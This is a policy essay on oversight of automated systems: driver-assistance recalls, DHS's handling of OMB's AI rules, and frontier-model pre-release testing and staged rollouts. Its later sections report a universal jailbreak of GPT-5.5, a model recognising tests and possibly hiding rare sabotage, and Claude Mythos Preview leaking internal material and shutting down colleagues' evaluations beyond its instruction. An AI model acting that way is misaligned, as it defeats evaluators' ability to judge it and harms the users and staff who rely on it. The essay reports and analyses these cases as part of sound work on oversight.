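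An authority can also approve something it later has to tighten. Until November 2026, the European version could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW then approved changes that included a new maximum of 10%, or 55 km/h on the same street. Tesla had asked for these changes at a time when it needed votes from other governments. Anyone who read the specification could have objected to the wide margin before the first sale, because finding it did not require long use.

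The Dutch authority reviewed these changes before Tesla made them, whereas in the United States a carmaker can send out an update first and NHTSA can object afterwards. Prior review can stop a bad update, but it can also delay an urgent repair.

Europe's process for approving driver-assistance software has been less open than America's process for correcting it. NHTSA publishes the number of crashes it has analysed and its reasons for opening and closing an investigation. Tesla asked the Dutch authority to keep its safety file sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could meet behind closed doors and extend a single country's approval to the whole EU.

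The comparison shows that Tesla had to wait for permission to sell in Europe, while American drivers had to wait for a remedy. It does not show which regulatory system makes driving safer. American and European roads differ, as do the drivers and their training. Tesla also adapts its software to local rules, and FSD in 2026 is a different product from the Autopilot that NHTSA investigated. Crash counts also depend heavily on who has to report. Of the 467 Autopilot crashes, 421 appeared in media reports or in reports that makers had to file under a standing NHTSA order, while only 12 appeared in complaints to the agency. Without such an order, a country could have just as many crashes while its regulator knew about very few of them.

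### A quicker recall

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has corrected some faults much faster. In September 2025 it updated the software its cars use to predict what other road users will do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, a company committee decided on 30 October to send out a special update, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November. Updating every car took 56 days from the first known case, whereas the Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation began. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault, but the fleet drove roughly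 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week.

Waymo could act quickly mainly because it owned every car. It could monitor the cars itself and had no other owners to notify or persuade to opt in. The fault was also narrow and came from a recent software change, whereas Autopilot's problem lay in how the whole system dealt with drivers. Outside pressure may also have helped, since NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, before Waymo decided on the update. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair.

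A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in a similar position, because it can change or withdraw the product for everyone at once. A developer that lets people download its model is in a worse position than Tesla because it can't update the copies.

The quick repair was incomplete. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that schools in Austin told NHTSA about five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, reports that it is investigating two incidents that happened there in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After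 the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot work out whether they became rarer per mile. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

Its recalls since then have depended on restrictions as well as repairs.

| Recall | Fault | Waymo's response by the time of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Cars slowed but might not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Put an interim remedy on every car |
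| June 2026 | Cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed | Restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Took its cars off freeways, with no software remedy yet |
| November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | Had already updated the software |

The two November recalls each seem to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Keeping cars off freeways works immediately, even if no one understands the fault, but the danger comes when the company lifts the restriction. Waymo had restricted freeway driving by June, but its cars were back on freeways by the autumn and were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. No one was hurt. California's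 Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars there, then banned Waymo from all the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country.

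## AI used by US Homeland Security before its assessments were finished

Federal agencies mostly check their own use of AI, whereas Tesla and Waymo answer to an outside regulator. The White House budget office, OMB, sets the rules, and each agency decides which of its systems the rules cover and whether it has followed them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a useful example because it published lists of its AI uses both before and after a deadline for finishing its assessments.

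### What the budget office requires

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025 counts AI as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that their AI meets this test. These include face recognition in law enforcement, tracking private vehicles over time in public places, and assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country.

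An agency that uses high-impact AI must follow a set of minimum practices:

- Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
- Complete an impact assessment before deployment, covering the system's purpose, its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it.
- Monitor the system for harm once it is in use.
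- Train the staff who operate it, keep people in charge of it and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe.
- Give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements.

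A pilot is exempt from the practices only if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency should still follow the practices where it can during the pilot. The officer can waive a practice only for a particular system, and only after finding that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year.

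The memo requires agencies to finish an impact assessment before deploying high-impact AI, but its table of deadlines gives them 365 days to implement all the minimum practices. That period seems to cover new systems as well as old ones, so it may have weakened the duty to assess first, like the cure periods that some states give private firms. An agency that launched a system during that year could argue that it didn't have to comply until April 2026. OMB is very unlikely to have intended this, because the requirement to assess before deploying would then have had no effect for the first year.

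### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Two DHS agencies use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They began using it in May 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued its memo.

ICE agents had been scanning faces with the app for eight months by the time DHS classed it as high-impact in its January 2026 inventory. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE was still working on the impact assessment then and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had not finished its monitoring protocols, and it had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

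ICE launched the app after relying on a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that agencies use to decide whether they need a full privacy assessment. Biometric Update reports that DHS policy calls for a full assessment when an app collects biometric and location data, and that the form stated that this app collects such data without notice or consent. If so, the form had already identified a serious problem, and ICE went ahead without the full assessment that might have dealt with it.

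It is less clear who tested the app. According to MeriTalk, DHS wrote that ICE "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the app's AI models. CBP runs the matching systems and may have tested them, but OMB does not excuse an agency from testing a model that someone else owns. An agency without access to the model must test it another way, such as by submitting queries and checking the answers. A test that CBP designed for its own work might not cover the conditions in which ICE agents photograph people they meet during enforcement operations.

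The missing appeal process would matter most if agents treated a match as conclusive. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, alleged that ICE was using the app to definitively determine immigration status. DHS's most recent known policy prohibited using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. Nine Democratic senators had already asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using the app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

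The updated inventory, dated 12 June 2026, still listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and in use by ICE, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). DHS now said it had established sufficient monitoring, but it gave no results or error rate. When DHS posted the update in July, FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the risk sections for high-impact uses. That is encouraging, but some entries in January had read "in-progress", so a filled-in field does not always mean that the safeguard is in place.

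ICE may have finished the work by 3 April and reported it late. The inventory doesn't show whether it did, because under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report whether they have tested a system and completed an impact assessment, but not when. An agency that did both a year after launch could truthfully report in July that they were done. The European data regulators' draft form includes completion dates, which would have shown when the work was finished.

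Meanwhile, DHS was extending the technology to more users. That June, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a department document set out plans to give local police face recognition that federal immigration agents use. Under M-25-21, a significant change in who uses a system, or where, can make an earlier assessment out of date.

### The inventory before and after the deadline

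DHS published its January AI inventory on the day it was due. It listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the January inventory with the July version. The table shows the changes most relevant to the deadline.

| AI use | January 2026 | July 2026 |
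|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (ICE) | High-impact and in use, with several safeguards unfinished | High-impact and in use, with monitoring marked as established |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, with safeguards in progress | A pilot, with the safeguard entries removed |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, with the risk sections filled in | Judged not high-impact, with the risk sections erased and no reason given |
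| Consular Consolidated Database (visa screening) | High-impact | Judged not high-impact, with a reason given |
| Real-Time Language Translation (ICE) | Not yet deployed | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact and in use, with testing unfinished | Retired |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | In use | Retired |
| Answer Engine (airport security) | Not classed as high-impact | High-impact, with its safeguards described |

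There is no public record of DHS stopping any of these systems for missing the deadline. It retired four uses between January and July, three of them high-impact, but did not link any of the retirements to the memo. The résumé tool is the most likely to have been retired for missing the deadline, because ICE had started using it in January without finishing the tests, the impact assessment or the independent review. But ICE may have dropped it for another reason, since NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool, perhaps the same one, sent untrained recruits to offices.

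Hurricane Score, which had been in use since February 2019, rated how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. Mackler (2026) points out in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that one of its inputs was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer monitoring could therefore raise the score, and the higher score could then justify closer monitoring. A reviewer could have spotted this fault in the list of inputs before launch.

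The license plate tool is the most suspicious entry. ICE had used it since September 2025, its safeguards were still in progress in January, and the deadline then passed. By July it was listed as a pilot, and pilots are exempt. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but it published no explanation. The exemption is meant for proposed uses, so it is odd to apply it to a system that had been in full operation for months.

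CBP's identity tool for travellers is harder to interpret. CBP had already filled in the risk sections, so it didn't reclassify the tool to avoid that work. There is also an innocent explanation for the erased entries, since OMB requires those fields only for deployed systems that the agency considers high-impact. However, OMB also told agencies to publish a summary of the reasons for each such decision, and the inventory has none for this tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, complained to FedScoop that the least explanation was given for the decision that most needed it.

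The entry for the translation tool suggests that the January inventory may have been inaccurate. If the new start date is right, ICE had been using the tool in immigration interviews for seven months while the public list described it as not yet deployed. There were also earlier gaps in the public record. According to Mackler, records released under freedom of information law show that ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory contained 23. EconoTimes reported that an audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that the department had listed internally but left out of the public inventory without formal justification. Comparing two public inventories can therefore miss systems that never appeared in either.

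The deadline probably still had some effect. DHS completed many entries that had been unfinished in January, although it might have done so anyway. Answer Engine went live on 11 June 2026, and the update published a few weeks later already described its safeguards. This launch was much closer to what OMB asked for than Mobile Fortify's was, even though DHS marked an appeal process for Answer Engine as not applicable.

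### The agency decides whether the rule applies

At DHS, the organisation that wants to use a system also decides whether the system is high-impact and therefore needs an assessment. Snap, by contrast, could argue that its risk assessment was good enough, but the UK regulator made the decision.

Reclassifying a system takes less effort than getting a waiver for it. A waiver requires a risk assessment specific to that system and an annual review, and it exempts the system only from the practices it names. To reclassify a system, an official has to explain in writing to the chief AI officer why it doesn't meet the definition, and then none of the minimum practices apply. The official, the chief AI officer and the independent reviewer of any impact assessment all work for the agency. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a mission's results decide which AI risks to accept,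 though those officials lose the most if the agency switches the system off.

OMB can ask to see these decisions, but its memo sets no penalty for a wrong one. The memo also gives the public no rights, so anyone the app misidentified would have to sue under some other law. The only consequence for the agency is having to stop using the system, which it has to impose on itself.

DHS exempted 46 of the 97 AI uses that it classed as high-impact or had to presume were high-impact. That share alone doesn't prove abuse, because OMB drew its list of presumed high-impact uses broadly and expected agencies to remove some systems from it. DHS says the visa database, for example, works as an advanced search function, and not every search tool is a principal basis for a decision.

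For most of the 46, DHS's stated reason was that the AI only supports a decision that people make. One of them, Palantir's ELITE, extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help ICE find people. DHS says the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check each lead before acting. OMB's wording partly supports this argument, because a tool can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. But under the memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so DHS can't rely on human review alone.

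In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that officers who have seen an AI's output can't then judge independently of it. Taken literally, this argument is too broad, since it would make almost any tool that officers consult high-impact. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, makes a stronger case about the surveillance towers at the border, which detect people and alert agents. DHS says the towers aren't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to an object. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. An agent can check an alert on arrival but can't review the people the tower failed to flag.

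Froude also reports that DHS exempted several tools because it did not fully rely on their outputs. That test is more lenient than OMB's, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

The department has since given its chief AI officer more discretion. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a DHS directive in effect since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told Wilkinson. Any waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally the officer still can't override M-25-21. But the same officer would usually be the first to judge whether a waiver is consistent with it.

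ICE says its AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting rules. Wilkinson had asked about a $125 million contract, awarded that September, for services that could monitor a million people. ICE replied that its information office "will assess" the role of any AI in the contract. The office could still do that before ICE used the system, but ICE had already signed the contract, so acting on a bad result would now cost more.

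Mackler proposes suspending any system that lacks a completed and published privacy assessment, and argues that existing law allows this. The asylum service, also part of DHS, has a tool that flags applications for extra scrutiny, and expanded it nationwide before the tool's privacy assessment was approved. A suspension rule would have stopped that expansion if someone outside the asylum service could have enforced it.

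### Other agencies and outside audits

Other departments besides DHS also missed the deadline or reclassified systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had handled the deadline. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. According to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, several Justice Department agencies had not completed their assessments when the department published its inventory, but said the work was in progress. This makes it less likely that DHS's delays were due only to its immigration mission, and many agencies seem to have treated the deadline as a goal rather than a requirement.

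DHS did better than some agencies at publishing its AI inventory. The Small Business Administration released its first inventory in March 2026, about two months late, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, criticised the agency for "not consistently" following the reporting requirements, as FedScoop reported. The GAO had found in February that DHS's inventory contained the required information. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, nevertheless conclude that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

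Both findings can be right, because the GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the required information, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether the public could judge a system's risks from it. The GAO also did its review before the April deadline. No auditor appears to have published a review of which systems DHS should have switched off when the deadline passed.

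## How long frontier models are tested before release, and when the results appear

Developers of frontier models usually publish more about their testing than Homeland Security does about its own. Many developers let outside groups test a model before release, then describe the results in the model's system card. They often leave out how long those groups had, which matters because a tester can do much less in three days than in a month.

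### The time outside evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen only spot-checked and corrected it, so the figures need confirming. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the same three working days for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. METR confirms that it received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other figures up to April 2026 rest on passages that miclchen quotes from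 system cards and evaluators' reports.

The two September 2026 entries in the table come from The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. SecureBio is a biosecurity group, and CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
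| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
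| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | No access before release | The Next Web |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI | Tested, length not given | The Next Web |

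Comparable figures are hard to find for models released since May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, cites tests by METR, but neither its summary nor the section introducing the outside testers gives the length of those tests.

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Most published testing times are less than half that. The closest was for GPT-5, which METR received on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before its release on 7 August. But METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, and miclchen could not establish whether its access continued after that.

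A shorter test doesn't necessarily break the code, which refers only to "most" risks and methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly calls 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Anthropic could argue that Opus 4.6 needed less because it came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The code dates from July 2025, so the testing times in the table from before then show what was normal before anyone had set a guideline.

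Developers don't seem to have given outside testers more time since then. METR had three weeks with o3 in April 2025, and no later figure in the table is higher. The guideline had little visible effect, but nobody was enforcing it, because the European Commission couldn't fine developers until August 2026. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if developers had ignored a real threat of fines.

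In July 2026 some evaluators said they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The table only partly supports this claim. AISI went from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6, but METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. Even earlier models seem to have been tested for much longer. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before release, although that period covers the whole programme and an individual tester may have had the model for only a small part of it.

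### What testers can do in a few days

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try known ways around the safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full abilities, or repeat a test that failed.

Obvious weaknesses can still be serious. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which would let users get around its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version. The early test apparently led to a fix, but the public had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

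Other questions take longer to answer. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and looked for signs of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and stated that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

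Apollo was right to decline, since a weak assessment might have reassured people more than it should have. But its decision shows that Anthropic did not require a conclusive result from Apollo before release.

After three days with Opus 4.6, AISI reported that it had seen no attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research. It also found that the model was better than its predecessors at recognising tests. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that the model might behave differently outside a test, or might sabotage research so rarely that the tests would miss it.

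Finding rare behaviour takes many tests. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, because the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in that many is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Running them takes computing capacity as well as time. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, Axios reports, so a week of access may allow less than a week's worth of testing.

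Longer testing has drawbacks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers need staff to oversee it, that it may delay a release, and that the model may change considerably in 20 business days. If it does, testers could learn less about the product from a month with an early version than from a week with the final one.

### What the figures leave out

miclchen included only models for which someone had published a testing time. Many others had outside testers for an unknown period, and they could have had more or less time than those in the table. The published times also mix different measures. OpenAI gave 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR gave three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days. A gap between access and launch isn't the same as time spent testing either, and Apollo has indicated that it tested Opus 4.6 for less than the 12 days between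 its first access and the release.

Outside evaluators often test a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved before training is complete, so the number of days they spend testing doesn't show whether their results apply to the released version. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final one. But with GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards that AISI had defeated.

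It also leaves out the developer's own work, which is most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes how the company evaluated several versions throughout training. One team wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and another criticised it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy then decided which safeguards the model needed. AISI's eight days were in addition to this work, so a short outside test doesn't mean that the developer tested the model for only a few days.

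Outside evaluators are valuable mainly because they are independent, but their independence is limited while companies decide who gets access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. For example, according to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a company had withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable American bodies did get access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. It may be a single exception, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the same time.

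### Late reports and missing tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023 and made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. Google did not answer when asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model.

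Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model. Nolan and Kahn do not report an explanation from OpenAI.

If Google's reply was accurate, it ran its tests on time and was late only in publishing the report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared eight developers in late 2025, found tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks in the card Google eventually published. The model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but not the more serious level that the threshold is meant to give warning of. Outsiders would have wanted to know this on release day, even if Google had taken it into account.

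None of the promises Nolan and Kahn quote includes a deadline, so Google could say it kept them by publishing eventually. California's SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to publish a report by the time they deploy a model.

Missing tests are harder to identify than late reports. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological or chemical risks for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max, though the companies may have run some privately. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed a gap in its testing of GPT-5, which allows critics to dispute its decision. It didn't repeat its safety evaluations on the Pro version, which uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the standard version's results a close enough guide.

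In 2026, Anthropic published its main reports on time. The cards for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are dated 9 June and 1 September, the days the models launched. SB 53, which took effect in January, can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic had also published the Opus 4.5 card by launch day in November 2025. The law may have made more difference to developers that used to publish late.

Supporting documents can still arrive after a model's launch. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic (2026) published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, only five days after the launch. An outside review by METR (2026) followed in March, when people had already been using the model for weeks.

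A system card published on time can still be unclear. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain how the company had run its evaluations. The Midas Project's separate complaint concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had not published.

### Whether to tie duties to the release date

Some researchers who want developers to disclose more think governments should not attach new duties to the release of a model. They argue that companies are in such a hurry to release that they will rush any work required first, and safety staff will waste time meeting the deadline. A duty triggered by release also does nothing about risks inside the company, where staff are probably using the model already, and it might never apply to a model the company keeps private. These researchers would prefer regular reports,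 perhaps every quarter, or a report within about a month of each release. They would also require a report on any unreleased model that a company has used internally for some time and that is much more capable than its released models.

There is some evidence of the rush. Anthropic described the outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice". On the day it launched Opus 4.5, it also corrected the model's system card, replacing a set of benchmark scores and revising its account of which test questions the model had trained on. After publishing the card for Claude Fable 5, it corrected its description of how it had graded another benchmark. These corrections concerned tests of ability, not safety, and small errors are likely in such long documents whatever the deadline.

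Regular reports would suit a company that releases models slowly. Anthropic dated the system cards for its major models 9 June, 24 July (*System Card*, 2026, for Claude Opus 5) and 1 September 2026, all within 12 weeks. A quarterly report could have come out after all three. Supporters of regular reporting would answer that results for one model also help in assessing the next, provided the safeguards have some margin. That argument is reasonable while each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Supporters accept that quarterly reports would be too slow if progress sped up greatly.

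If an assessment is due at a fixed point before launch, the company can still act on what it learns, and anyone can see whether it met the deadline. A regular report has neither advantage. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in 2026 because of the model's cyber capability. A report due a month after release could not have led to that delay.

A minimum wait may keep a fixed point for testing without encouraging companies to rush. Under an ordinary release duty, a company that finishes its tests sooner can launch sooner. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes that a developer send an auditor a *hash*, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising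 to 90. Rushing the tests wouldn't let the company use the model any earlier. The wait would also cover internal use, which answers the other main objection to release duties.

The proposal would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, and an auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Developers could keep training the model, because a ban on further training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The main weakness is that a company could run a few easy tests and wait for the days to pass, so somebody would have to check the quality of the work. Ten calendar days is also much shorter than the EU's 20 business days.

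Developers have started to move some testing earlier by choice. OpenAI has introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of models like GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it also said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Four days earlier, more than 100 people had asked all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, in the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

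Evaluators who follow a model through training can prepare their tests before the final version exists. Apollo might have been able to assess Opus 4.6 if it had started its further experiments months earlier. Earlier access would also shorten any delay to release, because most of a 20-business-day testing period could overlap with training.

Some checks must still happen just before launch, because developers keep changing safeguards until then, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Anthropic already divides the work to some extent. It published a general risk report in August 2026, and in the September card for Mythos 5.1 it explained how the new model affected that analysis. A law could similarly require regular reports on internal models and company practices, and a test of the finished model and its safeguards before each release. Developers would then have less to finish in the last few days,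 although outside evaluators might still need the full 20 business days for a model with substantially new abilities.

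## Staged rollouts and what decides whether they widen

A company that doesn't have time to test a system fully can at least limit who uses it at first. In a staged rollout, it gives the system to a small group, monitors what happens and then decides whether to let more people in. This is faster than waiting until testing is complete, and it exposes fewer people than launching to everyone at once. But it works only if the company is prepared to stop between stages.

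### What a small first stage can show

Suppose a chatbot fails seriously in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n.

| Conversations | Average number of serious failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

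Suppose a fault harms someone in one of every 100,000 conversations on average. A first stage of 10,000 conversations will probably harm nobody, so the company will probably learn nothing about the fault. After a million conversations, the company will almost certainly have had at least one failure to learn from, and ten on average.

A first stage without failures is weak evidence of safety. If nothing goes wrong in 10,000 conversations, the true failure rate could be one in 100,000, but it could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,300, which is about 30 times as high.

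The company also has to notice the failures. If its monitoring catches only one in five, on average five will have happened by the time it notices one. Perfect monitoring would cut that to one. Better monitoring reduces harm while speeding up learning, whereas shrinking the first group reduces both.

The first users must also resemble the later ones. Vetted security engineers can find bugs in a model, but their use won't show how well its safeguards hold up against criminals.

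A company could turn this arithmetic into a release gate by requiring, say, 300,000 monitored conversations without a serious failure before it gives more people access. With perfect monitoring, the chatbot in the example would pass only 5% of the time. But a chatbot ten times safer would still fail the test 26% of the time, delaying a product that may have been good enough. This may be one reason companies prefer to rely on their own judgement.

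### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. The stages differed in model size, not number of users, and anyone could download each version once it was out. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI commentator Zvi describes the delay as a general precaution because OpenAI didn't know what cheap machine-written text might do, though GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

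In 2026, Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview even among its own staff. It was worried because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use an early version, while a team ran about a dozen quick checks for signs that the model might act against the company. The team found no coherent harmful goals, research leaders approved the next stage, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

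The check missed the worst problems. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, the model posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it also shut down similar evaluations that colleagues were running.

In the model's system card, Anthropic said that the worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long tasks that were hard to simulate, and that a 24-hour limit had led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. It also acknowledged a tension between keeping the test group small and testing the model in settings as varied as those where it would later be used. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to what it saw, and it believes the final version is greatly improved. This is good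 evidence for monitoring a wider stage closely and against relying on a check that a model can pass in a day.

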